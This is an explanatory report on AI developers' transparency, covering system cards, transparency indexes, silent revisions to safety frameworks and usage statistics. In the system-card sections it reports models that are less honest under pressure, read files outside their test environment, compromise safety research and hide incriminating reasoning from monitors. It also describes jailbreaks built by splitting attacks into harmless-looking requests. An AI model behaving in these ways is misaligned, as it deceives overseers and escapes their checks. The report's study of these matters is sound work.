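Some people who bear the risks of AI never agreed to them. Customers can leave a company they think is too secretive, but the victim of a cyberattack cannot opt out of the model the attacker used. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders experience outcomes they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest". A defender of the companies could answer that bystanders do not individually consent to cars or chemical plants either, and that governments set limits on their behalf. Publication alone also would not let bystanders refuse the risks. The argument from consent therefore best supports informing someone who can act for the public, whether or not the public sees every detail.

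Companies also assess their own work, and may stand to earn billions from a favourable result. The best argument for letting them do so is that a company caught misleading people would lose customers and staff and might face fraud charges, though this deters companies only if they are likely to be caught.

Handing the evaluation to an outsider does not automatically solve the problem either. Dranove and Jin describe car emissions inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes brings in business, and certifiers that build a reputation for accuracy and later exploit it. Outsiders are better judges than the company only if they do not depend on its approval.

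Selective reporting can mislead people even when every published sentence is true. A company might report five dangerous tasks that its model failed and omit a sixth that it completed. Companies can fairly reply that they have to select, because nobody would read a complete record of their testing. A standard list of questions would make omissions visible, although some companies may object to it on free-speech grounds.

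Standard questions also create incentives. Dranove and Jin report that publishing hospitals' results may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and that companies may improve whatever they must disclose while neglecting the rest. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on the required tests without making it safer in other ways. Regulators could reduce this problem by changing some of the tests without notice, but that would make results harder to compare from year to year.

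### Giving different readers different detail

Charnock and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which companies give summaries to the public and the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This makes many of these disputes easier and reduces the harm that disclosure does to a company. For example, telling the public might hurt a company as much as losing 10 points on the safety scale, while telling a regulator hurts only as much as losing 2. If so, companies scoring below 20 would withhold their results from the public, but only those below 4 would withhold them from the regulator.

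Tiered disclosure addresses most objections about trade secrets, security and racing, because those concern what competitors and attackers would learn. It does less to relieve companies' fear of punishment. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing only summaries cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices concerning. They argue that disclosure still benefits companies by letting them fix a problem before it leads to a serious incident or legal action. This may persuade a company that expects to fix the problem anyway, but probably not one that profits from the practice. The people who most need to see the details may therefore have to compel such a company to provide them.

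When companies disclose information confidentially, the public cannot judge whether the regulator understood it or acted on it, and independent researchers cannot find mistakes in documents they never see. The regulator's files also become a target for thieves. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decided for itself which facts belonged in which tier. A stricter scheme would require companies to publicly list the subjects they had withheld information on, give a reason for each, and defer to the regulator if it disagreed. Readers would then know that a company was withholding something, which is what Milgrom's buyer needs to know before treating silence as bad news.

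## System cards and the scoring of company transparency

Most of what a developer publishes about a new model goes into its system card, and the developer chooses which tests to run, which results to report and how to word them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published cards two days apart, each for its most capable release up to then. Both cards disclose a lot, including some unflattering information, but readers still have to trust the company's judgement on several of the most important questions.

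### Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable is the public version of the model, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is a version of the same model for vetted customers, with looser safeguards. The company announced a successor on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

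Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, on several versions of the model. Testers can't tell whether a model could answer a question if it refuses to, so biology experts generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" copy, which lacked the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos with its safeguards off, and tested resistance to jailbreaks on Fable with its safeguards on. A score from an unprotected copy indicates what the model could do for someone misusing it without safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer could get from it. The card usually makes clear which version was tested.

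Many results are plain numbers. When Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The test left out the browser's outer defences, so breaking into a real computer would be harder. Given harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, the newer model's rate rose to 99.53%.

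Some numbers depend on more subjective judgements than they appear to. ExploitGym, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, requires the model to retrieve a secret string, which is hard to fake. An AI judge then decides whether the attack used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's tests the judge was the same model that had carried out the attack.

The most consequential findings in system cards are judgements. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the lower threshold.

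Anthropic put the model below the higher threshold despite some strong test results. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It also beat at least three-quarters of 57 human participants at designing RNA sequences, a task graded by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic based its decision on reviewers' findings that the model had few original ideas, planned poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The reviewers did not always agree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

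This conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic acknowledges being somewhat less confident in the result because it suspects that some of the failings were worse in the helpful-only copy the experts used than in the finished model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a broader complaint about the successor's card. He accepts Anthropic's decision on biology but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. A fixed cutoff would have drawbacks, since models outgrow tests quickly and a high score on a narrow task may mean little in a laboratory. Without one, though, an outsider cannot tell whether a model stayed below the threshold or the company started requiring more to count it as crossed.

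The same problem affects Anthropic's finding on AI research. Under its framework, the company assesses whether a model could replace all of its researchers and research engineers, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which it judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic concluded that neither had happened, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. It left many of its measures of acceleration out of the public version of its risk report because it considers them sensitive. Mowshowitz disputes the equivalent finding for version 5.2, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The missing measures matter more because this estimate is so close to the threshold.

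### What the outside testers did

METR also contributed to the September card. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning, but it ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

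In its summary, Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with its own low estimate of the risk. But METR says in a footnote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold. Someone who read only the summary might think METR had checked whether the model crossed Anthropic's threshold. The card does include a disagreement. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model improved their productivity.

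Anthropic itself reports the results of other outside tests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 help with cyberattacks and reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked harmless, and four of the ten led to a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. It may be right, but it gives no result to support this.

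### What the card leaves out

The card's training section names broad types of data, such as public web pages, private datasets and text from other models, and explains how Anthropic's web crawler behaves. It gives no quantities, no list of sources and no figure for computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

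Tests also disappear from one card to the next. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the scores predict whether the designs would work. These are good reasons, but dropping tests makes it harder to compare models over time, and the company alone decides when a test is no longer useful.

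*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card. Some depended on private test software or on settings unavailable to customers. Simula most sharply criticized Anthropic for reporting, beneath a reassuring headline, that British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. It found comparable problems in OpenAI's documentation, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors'.

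The September card does better at emphasizing unfavorable findings. Its opening summary states that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

### How OpenAI's card compares

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses even less about training data. It says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. But the card puts one piece of bad news in its opening list of seven points, warning that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, this is because Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

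The card's comparison of jailbreak resistance probably overstates how much safer Astra is than earlier GPT models against new attacks. OpenAI used attacks that its software had developed to defeat those earlier models, so they naturally do badly. OpenAI explains this, and it took half the attacks from a program that it had not used to train Astra. That helps to show that Astra didn't simply learn to recognise its training examples, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

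Anthropic and OpenAI cannot be ranked by comparing their percentages, because they run different tests. Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests covering 16 areas of its usage policy. OpenAI's main safety tests use difficult cases based on real conversations, chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them well, so a safer model could easily score lower on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in new ones, because the tests and the grading change.

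Both companies correct their cards after publication and log the changes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the June models two days after release, including charts that had labelled Fable as Mythos. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions after 19 days because it had configured the test wrongly. It also added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The logs are useful, but nobody outside OpenAI could easily have spotted the wrong scores before the correction.

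### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Each company writes its own system card, so comparing the cards requires a common set of questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that began in 2023, uses 100 questions, which it calls indicators. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what a company must disclose and an example of a satisfactory answer. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies, with no credit for partial disclosure.

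In 2023 the researchers gathered public information on ten companies, scored the companies, and let each one dispute its scores. The average was 37 and the highest was 54. In 2024 they instead asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These reports could include previously unpublished information, which then became public. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. According to Wan and colleagues, these new disclosures accounted for much of the rise in the average score to 58.

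For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using an AI agent to help find material they might have missed. They checked everything the agent found and, as in earlier years, discussed the evidence with companies. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

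The indicator for basic model information shows how strict the scoring can be. It covers a model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic discloses that Claude Fable 5 accepts text and images and replies in text, but it has not disclosed the model's size or architecture, so Anthropic would earn no point under the 2025 rule. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, each of the five facts had its own point, and Anthropic would have earned two for the same disclosures.

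Companies often fail this part of the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points in the entire model information category.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score in 2025 was 41, down from 58. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Much of the fall in the average came from a change in which companies Wan and colleagues scored, though they interpret the fall as a reversal of the previous year's progress.

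| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | 63 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | 22 |
| All companies scored | 58 | 41 |

Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points. The other 11 points of the fall came from losing five fairly open companies and adding DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The newcomers' low scores are evidence of how transparent the industry is, but they don't show that any company became more secretive.

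Part of the remaining six points comes from changes to the indicators, since the researchers deliberately demanded more for several of them and added new subjects. Working out exactly how much would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions. IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, still raised their scores substantially under the tougher rules. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

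A company's cooperation also affects its score. All nine companies had prepared reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only five, so the lack of a company report cannot explain all of Mistral's decline. Meta prepared a report and still lost 29 points. Only 30% of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier, which may be the clearest sign in the data that companies had become less willing to answer.

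Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, and about how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. The four business-focused companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) had their widest lead in disclosing how they built their models, where they earned about five times as many points, on average, as the others. Four companies are a weak basis for a general rule, and Amazon's total was below the average for all 13.

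A company that lets anyone download its model's weights may still disclose little else. Wan and colleagues found that, among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website. It predates both September cards, and its scores are for models that the leading companies have since replaced.

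### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers a wider range of conduct. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

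| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The institute campaigns as well as producing research. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

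A company could publish everything it knew about its models and still do badly on both of these indicators. A third indicator, on how a company engages with proposed safety regulation, also involves a judgement about which policies are good. The institute publishes its indicators and evidence, so readers can see these choices. But each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot remove the indicators they object to and recalculate the results.

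The remaining indicators in this area are closer to ordinary disclosure. They include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it describes how the model should behave, and whether it reports serious incidents.

### What companies earn points for

The two indexes can rank the same companies differently because they measure different kinds of transparency. DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as xAI in the Stanford-led index, which covers many technical details. xAI is slightly ahead in the institute's information-sharing grades, which give more weight to commitments and public policy. The two assessments were also about seven months apart.

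Neither set of scores shows that a company's disclosures are true. OpenAI's incorrect health scores would have earned the same credit for disclosure as the corrected ones, because scoring companies on whether they publish results doesn't involve rerunning the tests. The Stanford-led researchers can judge whether an answer is detailed enough, but a company that gave a precise but false figure for its computing power would probably earn the point.

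Openness also doesn't make a company safe. Every company in the institute's table has a grade for information sharing at least as high as its overall grade. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The scores are still useful for judging safety, because outsiders can at least examine and dispute what a company has published.

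Companies can also choose to earn the easiest points. Much of the new information in 2024 was about usage policies, computing power and the human labour behind training data, and several companies gained credit on labour by clarifying that they used none. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a company will answer the easiest questions only until its score is respectable.

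Because every item is weighted equally, a company gains as much from a sufficiently clear policy on keeping and deleting data as from adequately disclosing how far a model's training data overlapped with its test questions. In 2025, Anthropic earned points for almost everything that OpenAI did, but missed the point OpenAI gained for its data policy. Disclosing the overlap would help readers judge how far to trust the benchmark results in a system card, but none of the 13 companies did so adequately.

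## Safety frameworks and changes that go unannounced

Unlike a system card, which describes an existing model, a safety framework contains a company's promises about models it has yet to build. Outsiders can hold the company to those promises only if they notice when it rewrites them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with the companies' accounts of what had changed. The companies often omitted material changes or described them too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed.

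### What a framework promises

A typical promise has a threshold, a test and a consequence. The threshold is an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle with existing safeguards.

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. One specific commitment behind this pledge covered models that needed strong protection against theft, such as a model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a narrower one.

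| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model at least as capable as one that needs strong protection against theft | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Test | Monitoring the model's abilities during early training | Anthropic's assessment of the model and of its competitors |
| Consequence | Pause training until the protection is in place | Delay development and release as needed, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors at that level have strong safeguards |

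Anthropic had already introduced the protections in the old promise and said it would keep them, so the revision mainly affected more dangerous future models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from looser ones and will tighten them only if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

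A framework also includes rules for changing it. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company or have to give advance notice.

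### How Zhu measured silent changes

For 12 developers, Zhu collected every public version of their safety frameworks that could still be found. Seven had published more than one version, and Zhu traced their commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. This produced 710 entries, including commitments new in the later version.

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each one, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it elsewhere. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or the consequence. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if the company strengthened it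 in one respect but weakened it in another.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about each material change. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and quoted both phrases in its changelog.
- Partly announced: Microsoft doubled the maximum time between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, but told readers only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".
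- Silent: OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

Zhu calculates two rates from these answers:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The strict rate gives a company no credit for a vague hint, while the lenient rate gives it full credit.

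### A small revision, traced in full

Anthropic published version 3.1 of its safety policy in April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0, along with a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. On its website, Anthropic (2026) described "two minor updates", but it listed three in the policy's changelog. It considered none of them a significant substantive change.

Zhu found 61 commitments in this pair of versions. Anthropic had kept 56, weakened four and added one, for a total of five material changes. The redline marks all five, so both rates are zero. Without the redline, readers would have had only the website and the changelog, where Anthropic partly announced one of the changes and did not mention another. The strict rate would be 2/5, or 40%, and the lenient rate 1/5, or 20%.

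Anthropic only partly announced a change to the internal review of its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give feedback on each report. In version 3.1, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". In the changelog, Anthropic mentioned a change in how it used internal feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer had to be separate.

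The unannounced change affected which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to include an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.1 requires this only if the risks go significantly beyond those of any model that an earlier report covered. Suppose Anthropic reports on an unreleased model that is more dangerous than its public models, then starts using a second one that is equally dangerous. Version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to cover the second model, but version 3.1 does so only if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid repeating an analysis, but readers might never learn that the second model exists.

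Even with the redline, readers had to work out which nine of the 15 edits mattered. Anthropic also never said whether two of the five changes tightened or loosened the commitment.

### How much companies leave out

Companies published an account of what had changed for eight of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced in the main study.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
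| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The companies announced 140 of the 392 changes, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The unannounced share is therefore 64% if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 30% if they don't. These rates fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it.

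The totals also exclude the least and most open revisions. xAI made 88 material changes over four revisions without publishing any account of them, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic published redlines for five other revisions, and Zhu treats every change in those as announced.

Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words explaining version 3.0, its largest revision, but fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not mention removing a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

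Across all 12 pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are included, so companies were adding many promises while loosening old ones. Zhu also counted each change equally, so the loss of a pledge to pause training has no more weight than a longer gap between reviews.

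Companies were less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but when they weakened a commitment they were more likely to name the subject without saying what they had changed. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It deleted the "2x" and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

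### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. He checked a sample of 45 from the rest, made one correction, and accepted the remainder. To test consistency, Zhu had the same model repeat the whole exercise three times, re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed, and had fresh copies of the model code those entries again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

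These two models' answers closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but less closely on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on that question was about 0.6 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. They had a small effect on the strict rate, which on the sample was 52% and 55% using the two models' answers and 58% using Zhu's.

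The lenient rate is less reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The study is therefore better evidence that companies describe their revisions poorly than it is of how many changes they omit altogether. All the model coders were also versions of Claude, so they may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic wrote two of the eight accounts they were judging. Zhu has published the documents and codes, so other researchers could repeat the work with human coders.

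### Finding edits that companies do not announce

Companies sometimes edit a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that had been replaced in this way. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's name. But in early 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covered, so the framework no longer applied to a model that only equalled the most advanced ones.

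Catching an edit like this requires a saved copy of the old file. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that it doesn't measure how common these edits are or whether they tend to weaken the policies. A running log can still be more useful to a journalist or regulator who wants to question a company about a recent edit.

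Zhu would make companies do more of this work by requiring them to list every material change and its direction, which goes beyond the existing legal duties to explain revisions. The July 2026 changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes close to this, listing five changes and giving reasons for most of them. Anthropic now has to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. It also clarified that it would not consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Readers who dislike these changes can see what Anthropic did and dispute its reasons.

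### Weakened pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

AI companies were public about several of their largest retreats from safety commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pledge, and OpenAI disclosed in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Many smaller changes fit the description in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that the companies had "quietly backed away" from some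 safety protocols.

Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest defence of any of the four companies in February, before the institute's report was published. It offered three reasons for its revision. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

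Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning. They also point out that the old pledge was never unconditional, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think that keeping the pledge would have forced Anthropic either to pause and fall behind or to use the footnote to carry on, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. They prefer an openly weaker policy, but they criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the old one was binding. They worry that competitors will copy the weaker policy without the additional reporting that came with it.

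The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a pause in 2026, provided that major competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

### Whether the early promises were badly drawn

Companies probably weakened some commitments because of what they learned from trying to keep them. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company later concluded that this schedule forced staff to test often instead of testing well. Under Zhu's rules, moving from three months to six is a weakening even if the tests improve. Anthropic's policy also called for a safety margin that existing tests could not reliably establish. Strict thresholds can give a company a reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed them, because crossing one would require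 costly safeguards.

This explanation accounts for weaker promises better than for vague announcements, because a company that believes an old promise was a mistake can say so, as Anthropic did about its testing schedule. Zhu considers whether changelog writers record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. That would explain omissions, but not why they describe weakenings less clearly. This lack of clarity about weakenings fits an older sociological theory that organisations display what looks good and are quieter about the rest. But Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that staff may just be keener to promote new measures.

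Anthropic has partly replaced firm commitments with public goals that it can revise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of past goals, so readers can compare them with the reported results. In October 2026, Anthropic declared one goal complete almost three months early, after building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the company's public bug bounties. The record is easier to follow than many changelogs, but Anthropic sets the goals and decides whether it has met them.

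A company may still pause after dropping a pledge to do so. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The old pledge covered training as well as release.

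## What companies publish about use and its effects on society

System cards and safety frameworks mostly describe what a model could do. Once a model is on sale, people's conversations with it give the company much better evidence of what it actually does. Companies can't publish these conversations as they are, because they contain medical histories, business plans and other people's secrets. They publish statistics instead, and their methods limit what outsiders can learn. Use and its economic effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in the Stanford-led index, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published considerably more.

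### How a conversation becomes a statistic

To study how people use Claude, Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which it describes in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A researcher writes a set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. If a question has a fixed list of answers, the tool counts how often Claude gave each one. If a question is open-ended, the tool converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, groups answers whose numbers are close together, and has Claude describe each group. It drops or merges groups with too few conversations or accounts, so that nobody can trace a description back to one person. The researcher sees each group's description and size but never reads a conversation.

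OpenAI classifies individual messages into categories it fixed in advance. The first release of its Signals dataset, in February 2026, used 100,000 messages from each month. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, one program removes names and other personal details. A small model then labels each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context, for example by whether it probably relates to someone's job. OpenAI puts rare work activities into an "other" category and adds random noise to the totals, a technique known as differential privacy. The noise makes it very hard to infer anything about a particular message from the published figures.

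A sample of 100,000 messages is large enough for worldwide totals. If a third of the messages concern work, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.3 percentage points either way. For an American state with 500 messages in the sample, it would be about four points, not counting any noise OpenAI added.

The choice of conversations to sample probably matters more. OpenAI left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18, and accounts that were banned or no longer active. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But people who misuse ChatGPT are more likely to be banned, and some of the most serious worries about chatbots concern teenagers, so the dataset is a poor guide to misuse or to the risks for teenagers.

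Classifiers also make mistakes, some of which make the company look worse. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time. The tool's instructions also encourage it to describe harm clearly, so it may label ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using the tool's groups of conversations to estimate how common a harm is. When Anthropic checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but the check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions.

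OpenAI compared its classifiers' answers with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to share them. Anthropic found that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. OpenAI's classifiers could have the same weakness.

### What the latest figures show

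Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index in June. The previous edition covered a single week and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, one million conversations. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which lets it track use hour by hour. In chats and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly half at weekends.

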